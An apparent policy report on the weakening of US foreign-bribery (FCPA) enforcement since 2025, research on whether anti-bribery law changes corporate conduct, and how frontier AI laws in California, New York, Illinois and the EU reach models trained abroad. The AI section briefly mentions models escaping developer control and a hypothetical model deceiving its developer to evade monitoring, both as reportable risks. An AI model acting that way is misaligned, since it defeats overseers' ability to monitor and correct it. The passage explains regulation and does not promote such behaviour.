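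The public record does not show why the two cases ended so differently. Both involved senior executives of American companies, and the DOJ's central review had allowed both to proceed. The most obvious difference is that a US attorney intervened in the New Jersey case and nobody did in the Pennsylvania one.

Other prosecutions continued. In September 2025 a Florida jury convicted Carl Zaglin, who sold uniforms to the Honduran police, and he received eight years in prison. Asante Berko, a banker accused of bribing Ghanaian officials over a power plant, argued that his case was the sort of overreach the order condemned, since nearly all of the alleged conduct had happened abroad. The DOJ kept the charges.

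Arnold & Porter reports two guilty pleas in May 2026. Alfonso Wilson, a Texas executive, admitted conspiring to violate the FCPA over a $540 million drilling contract with Mexico's state oil company. Abraham Cigarroa Cervantes, a former finance director for the waste company Stericycle's Latin American business, pleaded guilty 11 days before his trial.

Hobson, Zaglin and Cigarroa all faced charges before the pause, so their convictions are little evidence of how many new cases prosecutors are bringing. Rovirosa's was the first new indictment after the pause, and the judge overturned the jury's verdict. The DOJ's FCPA unit still exists, but it had about a dozen prosecutors at the start of 2026, fewer than half as many as at the end of 2024. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and the staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and leadership on corruption.

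### The SEC's missing caseload

The executive order did not directly cover the SEC, but one of its senior enforcement officials said in March 2025 that the agency would "follow the lead" of the DOJ. The SEC filed no FCPA action that year and had filed none in 2026 by mid-July.

The SEC has not announced the end of its FCPA unit, but the unit no longer appears in the agency's directory. The unit's chief, Charles Cain, retired in April 2025 and has had no successor. Gibson Dunn understands that the remaining staff moved to other parts of the enforcement division, where they may still handle bribery cases.

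Opening a case has also become harder. Since March 2025, staff have needed a vote of the full commission for a formal order of investigation, which allows them to issue subpoenas. Senior enforcement staff could previously approve these orders themselves.

The SEC's absence affects the accounting provisions most, because the SEC, unlike the DOJ, can sue over inaccurate books without proving intent. If the SEC brings no cases, a listed company with a false entry in its accounts faces little risk from American authorities unless prosecutors can prove that someone knew the entry was false.

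### The Adani case

In October 2024 a grand jury in Brooklyn indicted Gautam Adani, one of India's richest men, and seven others. Prosecutors alleged a plan to pay Indian officials about $265 million in bribes for solar contracts. They said Adani and two colleagues then lied about the plan to American lenders and investors while raising billions of dollars.

Prosecutors charged Adani, his nephew Sagar and another executive, Vneet Jaain, with fraud rather than under the FCPA, because Adani's renewable energy company traded on Indian exchanges and was not an issuer under the act. They brought the FCPA conspiracy charge against five men connected with Azure Power, an Indian solar company whose shares had traded in New York. Four of the five also faced an obstruction charge. None of the eight came to the United States to answer the indictment.

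According to the judge's *Memorandum & Order* (Garaufis 2026), the DOJ's review period ended in August 2025 with no decision. That month Adani hired Robert Giuffra, who is also a personal lawyer to Trump. Between February and April 2026, Giuffra's firm sent the DOJ about 600 pages of argument and expert evidence. Giuffra twice told officials that, as part of a resolution, the Adani Group would be willing to carry out a publicly announced plan to invest $10 billion in the United States. On 11 May, Joseph Nocella, the US attorney in Brooklyn, wrote that his office "categorically rejected" that part of the offer.

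A week later the DOJ asked Garaufis to dismiss all charges permanently. In a one-paragraph motion, it said it had decided not to spend more resources on the case. Gautam and Sagar Adani had just agreed to pay the SEC $18 million to settle its lawsuit, and on the day of the motion a group company agreed to pay the Treasury $275 million over apparent breaches of sanctions on Iran.

Judges have little say over deferred prosecution agreements, but under federal rules the DOJ needs a judge's permission to drop an indictment. Judge Garaufis ordered the DOJ to give its reasons.

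Trent McCotter, who had made the decision, replied in a letter dated 4 July, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Gautam S. Adani et al* (2026). He called the matter "a foreign case" that India could handle better than prosecutors in Brooklyn. He wrote that Indian authorities had examined many of the allegations and found no actionable misconduct, and that no investor had lost money. He added that the main evidence and witnesses were in India and that the defendants would probably never appear. In his view, the bribery charges also did not meet the 2025 guidelines, because the case involved no cartel, no harm to American companies and no threat to national security. McCotter said he had decided to drop the fraud charges before anyone mentioned the investment.

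Some of these reasons are sound. A prosecutor with few staff can sensibly give up on defendants whom nobody expects to arrest, although police in Panama caught Jald Jensen 13 years after the DOJ announced charges against him. The argument that the case was foreign would count against almost any FCPA case, because they all involve a foreign official and most of the evidence is usually abroad. McCotter had pointed out that "India" appears more than 200 times in the indictment, and Garaufis replied that "United States" appears 108 times.

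On 10 August 2026 Garaufis permanently dismissed the fraud charges against Adani, Sagar Adani and Jaain. He accepted that the companies' assurances about bribery might have been too vague to support a conviction, and was satisfied that the $10 billion had played no part in McCotter's decision. But he called the irregularities in that decision "concerning", according to CBS News' *Judge grants DOJ's request to dismiss charges against billionaire Adani*. He wrote that McCotter had worked largely with the defence lawyers, and apparently without the agents and prosecutors who had built the case.

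Garaufis did not dismiss the FCPA and obstruction charges against the other five men. He gave the DOJ until 31 August to support its reasons. McCotter sent two more letters, but Garaufis found that they added no evidence and refused again on 3 September, The Wire reported. The DOJ then asked an appeals court to force the dismissal. Garaufis appointed a lawyer to represent him, according to MLex's *US judge taps attorney as DOJ seeks to force dismissals*. In his brief, he argued that an appeals court should not step in while his work on the motion was "unfinished" (MLex's *No reason to force dismissals in Adani corruption case, US judge says*, 2 November).

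No judge can make the DOJ take the five men to trial, whatever the appeals court decides. The dispute matters mainly because a later administration could revive charges still pending, but not charges that a court has dismissed permanently.

Two career prosecutors withdrew from the Adani case after the motion to dismiss. In September the DOJ fired one of them, Andrew Tyler, over alleged ethical violations, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Federal prosecutor who withdrew from dismissed bribery case against Indian billionaire Adani*. The sources gave no details, so it is unclear whether the firing was related to the case. Other prosecutors may still take it as a warning.

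### The Smartmatic case

In October 2025 prosecutors added SGO Corporation, the British parent of the voting-machine maker Smartmatic, to an existing case against several individuals. SGO was the first company indicted under the FCPA since Lindsey Manufacturing in 2010. Prosecutors allege that Smartmatic executives paid more than $1 million in bribes to the chairman of the Philippine election commission to win contracts for the 2016 election. SGO has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due in January 2027.

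After the 2020 presidential election, Trump's allies accused Smartmatic of helping to rig the vote, and the company sued some of them and Fox News for defamation. In March 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss the indictment as vindictive and selective, arguing that the government was punishing it for those lawsuits and had spared similar companies. The DOJ answered that career prosecutors had opened the investigation in 2018 and that the department indicted the company only after settlement talks failed.

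The judge in the Smartmatic case has found "some evidence" of vindictive prosecution and will review documents on how the government decided to bring the charges, according to MLex's *Smartmatic vindictiveness claim against US government backed by evidence, judge says* (4 November 2026). The finding allows that review but does not uphold the claim. Smartmatic could lose the claim and still win at trial, or the reverse.

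Smartmatic, a British company, allegedly bribed a Philippine official over a Philippine election, which has as little obvious connection to American interests as the alleged bribes in the Adani case. The DOJ can point out that, unlike in the Adani case, the company and two of its executives are before the court and can stand trial. But an outsider could not have predicted from the guidelines alone which case the DOJ would pursue.

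### Deterrence and the five-year limit

Those who argue that the Act still has force can point to Zaglin's eight-year sentence and to the jury verdicts and guilty pleas since. An executive considering a bribe cannot know whether his case will end like Coburn's or like Hobson's, and a small chance of prison may be enough to stop him. Companies have less to fear, since they cannot go to prison and have seen prosecutors close many investigations without explanation.

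Unpredictable enforcement also changes how companies spend money. If the outcome of a case depends on who reviews it in Washington, a well-connected lawyer may look like a better investment than a compliance department. No court has found that influence decided the Adani or Smartmatic cases, but a company could still conclude that it did.

The limitation period is the best argument for caution, because prosecutors have five years to charge a bribe, which is longer than a presidential term. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, and new officials could then still bring charges over bribes paid after 20 January 2024. A company that pays a bribe in December 2026 could be charged until December 2031.

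However, an investigation of average length, about 39 months, that began on the new president's first day would end in April 2032, too late to prosecute any bribe paid before April 2027. More than two years of bribes paid since the pause would go unpunished unless prosecutors gained extra time. A court can pause the deadline for charges for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from another country, and companies that want credit for cooperating often agree to an extension. A new administration would still need to know which bribes to investigate, and it would inherit fewer open files and fewer experienced staff.

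In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to extend the limitation period for FCPA offences to ten years. The extension would lapse eight years after becoming law. Under a ten-year limit, a 39-month investigation could cover bribes paid as early as April 2022.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Under a 2003 Supreme Court ruling, *Stogner v. California*, Congress cannot revive a criminal charge once the deadline for bringing it has passed. For a single bribe paid in April 2022, the ordinary deadline is April 2027. If Congress passes the bill after that, it will be too late for that bribe, and each further month of delay will put another month of old bribes out of reach.

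## Whether the law changed what firms do abroad

Critics of the FCPA say it drives American companies out of foreign markets, and defenders say it deters them from paying bribes. Both claims assume that the law changes what companies do, which economists and political scientists have tried to check since the 1980s.

### Why bribery is hard to count

Both parties to a bribe hide it, so researchers mostly see the cases that somebody discovered, which makes case counts a poor measure of bribery. The jump in FCPA actions between 2004 and 2010 could mean that companies paid more bribes or that prosecutors looked harder. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because a government that prosecutes its own companies vigorously will seem to have the most corrupt ones.

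Surveys have a different flaw, because a stricter law gives managers a reason both to pay fewer bribes and to admit fewer of them. Companies from countries outside the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention are also an imperfect comparison for companies from member countries. Jensen and Malesky (2017) point out in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* that the convention's original members were among the world's richest and most democratic countries and accounted for 64% of global exports.

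Researchers have studied bribery indirectly, using evidence such as where companies invest, how their share prices move, and surveys that conceal each person's answer.

### Investment after 1977

*Forbidden Payment* (Hines 1995) found that four measures of American business activity in countries where bribery was common all fell sharply after 1977. Hines concluded that the United States had weakened its own companies' competitive position without doing much to reduce the importance of bribery.

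Other researchers disagreed. John Graham found in 1984 that the FCPA had not affected American companies' market shares abroad, and two papers published in 2000 found no statistically significant effect on investment. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter review both sides in *Policeman for the World* (2020) and note that most of this research covers the years soon after Congress passed the law.

The authorities brought few cases in those years, so the period tests the effect of having the law more than the effect of enforcing it. Perlman and Sykes (2017) write in *The Political Economy of the FCPA* that sparse enforcement muted worries about competitiveness for many years. A sharp withdrawal is therefore surprising, though cautious managers may have obeyed the law before they learned how seldom prosecutors used it. Hines's result also cannot be attributed to the FCPA alone, because Congress had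 introduced tax penalties for foreign bribes in 1976.

All these studies measure business activity, not bribes. An American company that left a corrupt country might have been unwilling to pay bribes, or honest but afraid of what a local agent would do in its name.

### Investment after prosecutors became active

Christensen and colleagues studied the surge in FCPA cases that began in the mid-2000s. The bribery ban's wording had not changed since 1998, so their study is mainly about enforcement. Until 2005 there were almost no cases against foreign companies. Of the 337 corporate cases they collected for 1977 to 2017, 101 were against foreign companies.

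After the surge in enforcement, direct investment from OECD countries in countries with a high risk of corruption fell by about 2.9%, measured against the size of the investing economy. American companies did not cut back more than companies from other OECD countries. The fall was also about the same whether or not the investor's own government enforced its bribery law, which suggests that companies were reacting to American prosecutors.

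In a second test, which used individual companies, foreign companies from OECD countries that had shares listed in New York or a business in the United States cut their capital spending in high-risk countries by about 16% more than foreign companies without those ties. Companies covered by the FCPA also spent about 43 days (34%) longer checking a business before buying it in a high-risk country.

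The main weakness is that the Sarbanes-Oxley accounting rules took effect in the same period and also applied to foreign companies listed in New York. Companies whose accounts were hard to control made the largest cuts in high-risk countries, as one would expect if either law was responsible. Comparing high-risk with low-risk countries reduces this problem but does not remove it.

*Reversing the Resource Curse* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2024) found signs of more economic activity around mines and other extraction sites in Africa after the surge in enforcement, even though less investment could hurt the countries that the law is supposed to help. Light at night, measured by satellite, increased by 15% within 10 kilometres of the affected sites and by 5% within 25 kilometres. Paid employment also rose.

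Light could have increased for many reasons, including good years for mining in the mid-2000s. But the researchers also found in survey data that after 2004 people near the affected sites were 8% less likely than people elsewhere to say that government officials were corrupt, according to Chicago Booth's *How to Fight Corruption*. Together, the two results make it more plausible that local people gained because officials took less, even if some companies stayed away.

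### Whether a bribe still pays

Enforcement can make companies more cautious and still leave bribery profitable. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, tested this with all 143 bribery cases that American authorities brought against listed companies between 1978 and May 2013. They treated a bribe as an investment whose expected profit is

*X* − *B* − *p* × *C*

where *X* is the value of the business won, *B* is the bribe, *p* is the chance of being caught and *C* is the cost of being caught.

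They took the value of the business won (*X*) and the size of the bribe (*B*) mostly from the authorities' documents. The cost of being caught (*C*) includes fines, legal bills, monitors, the correction of false accounts and any loss of reputation, which they inferred from the fall in the share price. On average, the business was worth 3.25% of the company's market value, the bribe cost 0.58%, and being caught cost 5.06%.

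The chance of being caught is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody knows which companies paid bribes without being caught. The researchers built a statistical profile of the companies that the authorities had caught, using traits such as size, debt and the level of corruption where they operated. Of 6,857 listed companies with foreign sales, 1,567 matched the profile for at least five years in a row, and the authorities had caught 100 of those. That gives a 6.4% chance of being caught over the whole period, not per year.

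The expected profit was therefore 3.25 − 0.58 − (0.064 × 5.06), or about 2.35% of the company's value. It would have been zero if the chance of being caught had been 52.8%, or if being caught had cost 8.3 times as much.

For most companies, bribery paid even after they were caught:

| Average, as % of market value | All cases | Without fraud charges | With fraud charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the business won | 3.25 | 3.15 | 4.25 |
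| Bribe | 0.58 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| Total cost of being caught | 5.06 | 2.37 | 31.40 |
| Profit or loss after being caught | −2.39 | +0.42 | −29.89 |

Only 13 companies also faced charges of financial fraud, and they account for the average loss. Lost reputation alone cost them almost 19% of their value. Companies that had only paid bribes suffered no measurable loss of reputation. Customers and investors did not seem to mind the bribery, so the law was almost the only thing that made it expensive for these companies.

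The estimated 6.4% chance of being caught depends on the assumption that companies that escaped resemble those that were caught. If prosecutors pursue a certain type of company, the profile of bribe-paying companies describes their targets and may miss others. Different settings in the model gave estimates between about 2% and 7.5%. But the conclusion that bribery was profitable holds for any chance of being caught below 52.8%.

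Two other limits of the study matter more. First, the 6.4% is an average over 36 years, but 107 of the 143 cases began in or after 2004, so a company that paid a bribe in 2008 probably ran a higher risk. Second, the sample includes only companies that chose to bribe, so it omits those that decided against it because they expected to lose money. The study is good evidence that penalties were too low to stop the companies that bribed, but it cannot show how many others the penalties deterred. It also leaves out the effect of prison on managers, 31 of whom received sentences averaging 15 months.

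### A survey of firms in Vietnam

Jensen and Malesky came closer to measuring bribery itself. They used a yearly survey of foreign companies in Vietnam from 2010 to 2016 that included a list experiment. In a list experiment, researchers show some managers a list of harmless activities and show others the same list with bribery added. Each manager says only how many of the activities the company has done, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.75, about 25% of the companies paid bribes, but no manager has admitted to it.

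The study looked at what happened after 2010, when the OECD Working Group on Bribery began its third round of reviews (Phase 3). Earlier rounds had focused on each country's laws and how the country applied them. Phase 3 looked at whether governments were punishing companies, and its reports discussed individual cases.

Before the change, companies from member countries, mostly Japanese and South Korean, were slightly more likely to bribe than companies from non-members, mostly Taiwanese and Singaporean. Overall, about a quarter paid "informal fees" when registering their business. After 2010, the share of companies from member countries that paid these fees fell by nearly 20 percentage points. The results for bribes to win government contracts were inconclusive.

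The fall in bribery came from a small group of companies whose home governments actively enforced their bribery laws. Bribery stayed about the same among companies from members that rarely prosecuted. Every member had banned foreign bribery, so this is the clearest evidence that enforcement matters more than the existence of a law. Membership may still have had some effect, since bribery by non-members' companies rose over the same period. Jensen and Malesky suggest that companies from members with weaker enforcement held back because they feared appearing in a review.

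The Vietnamese result seems to conflict with the finding by Christensen and colleagues that investment fell equally whether or not the home government actively enforced its bribery law. The two studies measure different things, and many of the companies in Vietnam probably had no American listing or business, so only their own governments were likely to punish them. The Vietnamese study also covers just one country and includes few companies from countries with active enforcement.

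### Leakage

The rise in bribery by non-members' companies surprised Jensen and Malesky, who offered several explanations in an article for general readers. Bribery might have been increasing throughout Vietnam, or officials might have demanded more from companies that could still pay. The treaty might also have driven members' companies out of some industries and left the rest less competitive.

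Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) modeled the last explanation mathematically in *“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes*. Leakage occurs when a rule reduces some conduct among those it binds but increases it among those it does not. In the model, a company outside the treaty has a better chance of winning a contract once its regulated rivals stop bribing. The contract's value stays the same, so the expected return on a bribe rises. Less productive companies, which would lose a fair contest, are the most likely to take advantage.

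The Vietnamese data fit the model in several ways. More productive companies bribed less. After 2010, countries that enforced the treaty supplied a smaller share of the foreign companies and capital entering Vietnam. Companies from those countries were also more likely to pass bribes through local subcontractors, so some of the apparent fall in bribery may have been better concealment. *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, from the Duke Center for International Development, reports that bribery by non-members' companies rose enough to cancel out the decrease among members' companies. But the model's central claim, that competition causes the shift, remained untested.

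Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, tested it worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. Because active prosecutors at home can make a country's companies look more corrupt, they used only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country. They compared companies from members that had entered Phase 3 with all others, and measured how much the two groups competed in the same foreign markets.

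The result depended on competition:

- Where the two groups hardly competed, cases involving members' companies fell by about as much as their average number before Phase 3, with no sign of leakage.
- Where they competed more, cases involving outside companies rose.
- At the highest levels of competition, cases involving outside companies rose by nearly twice as much as cases involving members' companies fell.

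The treaty therefore seems to have reduced bribery in some markets and increased it in others. Bribery shifted to companies based in countries that had not joined the treaty or had not yet reached Phase 3, and these companies competed with regulated rivals in the same industries and host countries.

Leakage also makes a simple comparison of the two groups misleading. Suppose 25% of the companies in each group pay bribes, and then the share falls to 15% among members and rises to 35% among outsiders. The gap is now 20 points, although the members' share fell by only 10. If the groups are the same size, as many companies pay bribes as before. The study's overall estimate, that bribery fell by 135% more among members' companies, partly reflects this effect, since no group can reduce its own bribery by more than 100%.

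The estimates still need caution. The estimated fall equals the whole earlier average, yet the French company Balt was paying bribes years later, so members' companies had not all stopped. The study counts only discovered bribes, and 307 of its 658 cases were still open or had no known outcome. American prosecutors first brought 231 of the cases, so a change in American priorities could affect the count, but the results were similar when the researchers excluded those cases.

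Phase 3 is also an imperfect marker of enforcement. Members brought 259 cases in 2005–2009 and 641 in 2010–2014, but American cases had been rising for years before the Phase 3 reviews began. However, the researchers tested the earlier round, Phase 2, and found no comparable effect. Members already had the laws in place by then, so this again points to enforcement rather than the laws themselves.

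If rules for AI developers bound companies from only some countries, the conduct they restrict could shift in the same way to companies outside the rules, especially where the two groups competed closely.

### Share prices after the pause

The February 2025 order removed much of the threat of enforcement while leaving the law in place. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025), in *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, studied how investors reacted. Their sample was 261 companies that had faced an FCPA case or investigation and had securities trading in the United States. They predicted each company's daily return from the shares of large companies that had never been FCPA targets, then compared the prediction with the actual return.

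On the day of the order, the former targets' returns were 0.69 percentage points higher than predicted, a gain of about $160 million for the average company and $39 billion in total. A matched group of 236 similar multinationals with no FCPA history did not gain. The 12 companies known to be still under investigation gained most, about 4.2 percentage points by the end of the week.

Crippa and colleagues conclude that investors expected bribery to become more profitable. The evidence for lower penalties is strong, but the evidence about future bribes is weaker, because a company under investigation for an old bribe is worth more if prosecutors drop the case, even if it never pays another bribe. Still, the size of the gain suggests that investors took enforcement seriously. In the figures from Karpoff and colleagues, the expected penalty for a company that was paying bribes was only about 0.3%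 of its value.

The study also estimates a much larger gain, about $6.5 billion per company, more than a month later. Across 261 companies that would total about $1.7 trillion, which is hard to attribute to a pause in bribery cases. The one-day figure is more credible because less unrelated news can affect it.

### Contracts lost to rivals

Whether the FCPA puts American companies at a disadvantage, as Trump claims, depends on who their rivals are and which period one looks at.

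When only the United States had such a law, Hines found that American companies lost business, and an earlier study by Paul Beck and colleagues found that foreign companies took advantage. Both findings are disputed, as Graham's work shows. Similar effects appeared when the OECD treaty extended the ban to more countries. *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (D'Souza 2009) studied exports, and later reviewers count it among the studies that found members did less business in corrupt countries.

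The argument that the law puts American companies at a disadvantage is now weak when their rivals come from other rich countries. Christensen and colleagues found that American companies cut their investment no more than other OECD companies did after prosecutors began charging foreigners. They also found that, on average, companies from non-OECD countries did not fill the gap. Some countries that were already investing in high-risk places invested more, but not enough to replace what OECD companies had withdrawn.

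The complaint has more support when it concerns rivals that neither the FCPA nor the treaty restrains. The leakage studies found that such companies bribed more where they competed closely with regulated ones. Crippa and colleagues name China and Singapore as examples of countries whose companies bribed more. The worldwide study counted bribery cases, not contracts, so it does not show how much business moved to these rivals. The movement of investment in Vietnam suggests that some did.

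A ban can also help the companies it binds, because officials have less reason to demand money from a company that is clearly barred from paying. In a separate study of foreign investment, Crippa argues that this advantage outweighs the drawbacks in moderately corrupt countries, while in extremely corrupt ones the law mostly keeps companies away. Crippa concludes that common international rules do not necessarily harm the companies that follow them.

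The share prices do not support the president's argument either. If the FCPA had been holding back American multinationals in general, the matched companies should have gained from the pause as well. Some of the largest gains went to foreign companies, including Toyota, Siemens and HSBC. Axios' *Who benefits from the White House pause on fighting corruption* (2025) reports legal scholar Rachel Brewster's view that foreign companies feel less constrained than American ones by other American laws on corporate conduct. A pause might therefore embolden them more. They also have much to gain from a pause, because the United States brought 59% of the world's corporate foreign bribery cases between 2000 and 2018.

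## What AI developers must do now, and whether it follows them abroad

The FCPA applies to Americans overseas because Congress explicitly wrote it that way. Laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly apply on other grounds, such as whether people in the state use the model. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same companies. Congress has so far only debated bills.

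### Which developers have duties

The three state laws share most of their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text that the other two states copied. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

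The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, although its AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Only a handful of models exceed the American threshold today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

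### What they must publish, report and keep

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

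The company writes the framework itself and can be fined for breaking it. It can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework could be useful abroad because it has to cover the developer's frontier models in general and explain how the company protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the company promises a level of security without limiting it to American sites, the promise also applies in a foreign data centre.

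A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must also send California's emergency services office a confidential summary of the risks of using their models internally. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years.

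The main differences between the laws are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
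| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | Independent evaluators for most new frontier models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to California's | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's deadlines and its rule on evaluators come from the Code of Practice, which explains how a developer can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

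New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original penalties were $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million, or 3%.

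Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a civil penalty under either law.

### When the laws reach a model trained abroad

SB 53 imposes duties on developers that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, and it does not mention where the training takes place. Crowell & Moring reads all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include every major developer in the world.

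That reading is safest once a model is on sale in the state. For an unreleased model, the law's reach depends largely on where the company is run. California's courts, like federal ones, apply a presumption against extraterritoriality, which the state's supreme court used in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) to reject claims about work done in other states. A San Francisco company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi would still have a weak argument against SB 53, because its managers write the framework, assess the risks and send the reports from California. A company run from London that had not released the model in California would have a much stronger argument.

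The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the RAISE Act to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in the state. A model trained overseas by a company with no staff in New York falls outside the Act until someone uses it there. But if researchers in a Manhattan office helped design the model, the state could argue the company developed it partly in New York.

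Large developers that do any of these things in New York must also file a disclosure statement listing their owners, offices and contacts, and renew it every two years. They do not have to list their data centres or say where they train their models.

A similar filing rule takes effect in Illinois in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. The state can fine a developer up to $1,000 a day for failing to file, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. That comes to at most $365,000 a year. Like California's, the act's sections on frameworks and incident reports do not specify a location.

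The EU Act applies to companies outside Europe that put a general-purpose model on sale in the EU, and METR reads it as also covering models that a company *will* deploy there. The definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and the Act's preamble excludes some purely internal uses. But Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and a developer can learn this before training ends. A company that plans a European release may therefore have to notify the Commission of a training run in the Gulf that no American state requires it to announce.

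The answers for a model trained abroad by an American developer look roughly like this:

| | Not yet used in the jurisdiction | Used there only by the company's staff | Released to customers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably applies if the company runs its business from California | Applies | Applies, with a transparency report |
| New York | Applies only if part of the development took place in the state | Applies | Applies, with a transparency report |
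| Illinois | Unclear | Applies | Applies, with a transparency report |
| EU | Applies in part if the company plans a European release | Usually does not apply unless the company plans a release | Applies, with a report before release |

None of the three state laws requires a developer to test a model before training begins or to get permission for the training run. The closest requirement is that the framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". A model that sits unused in a foreign data centre may never reach either stage.

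Incident reporting would also miss some serious events. If thieves copied a finished model's weights from a data centre overseas, the developer might have nothing to report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which count unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious theft of weights within five days. If a model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, the incident could be reportable in California even without any injury, provided that it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

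A foreign subsidiary with no sales still counts as a large developer if its parent has enough revenue, because the definition counts affiliates' revenue. This prevents one simple way around the rules. A parent that orders its subsidiary to start a training run has also arguably "initiated" the training itself. FCPA prosecutors have a harder task with foreign subsidiaries, but a state attorney general would still have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over the subsidiary.

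### Overseas data centres and listed developers

American developers have announced large computing projects abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. In November 2025 Elon Musk's xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Such sites can train new models or run finished ones for customers. The state laws treat these uses differently, because a model that serves American customers from Abu Dhabi is already on the American market, while a model still being trained in Abu Dhabi is not.

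Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have shares listed in the United States and are therefore issuers under the FCPA. A developer whose shares do not trade publicly may not be an issuer, but would become one if it went public. Staff at many leading AI companies hold shares that they can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

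The FCPA's accounting rules would require a listed developer to record what it paid for a foreign training run, but not what the model could do or whether anyone had tested it.

### Voluntary rules and federal bills

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Because the process is tied to release, it would not cover a model that a company trained abroad and kept to itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that by September Trump was resisting calls from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk for more oversight.

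The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, takes an approach similar to that of the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* shows that the bill would define frontier developers and catastrophic risk, provide for independent verification organisations, and write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law as part of the Commerce Department.

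The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. Companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute covered models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could forfeit assets and lose the right to operate.

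This is the only one of these measures that would directly restrict training, so its reach abroad matters most. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy such a system. It proposes to address development in other countries through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. It does not mention Americans who work overseas.

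The phrase "no person" is probably too general to cover conduct abroad, as the words "no employer" were in the Siemens whistleblower case. Congress can expressly extend a criminal ban to American nationals abroad, as it did with the ban on making biological weapons.

Part of the bill might still reach a foreign training run. A separate ban forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy systems with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A parent company that paid for a run in Abu Dhabi from its California account would have funded it in the United States. If its engineers copied the finished model back to the United States, the company would also possess it there. An American engineer who moved to Abu Dhabi and worked for a locally financed company would be much harder to charge.

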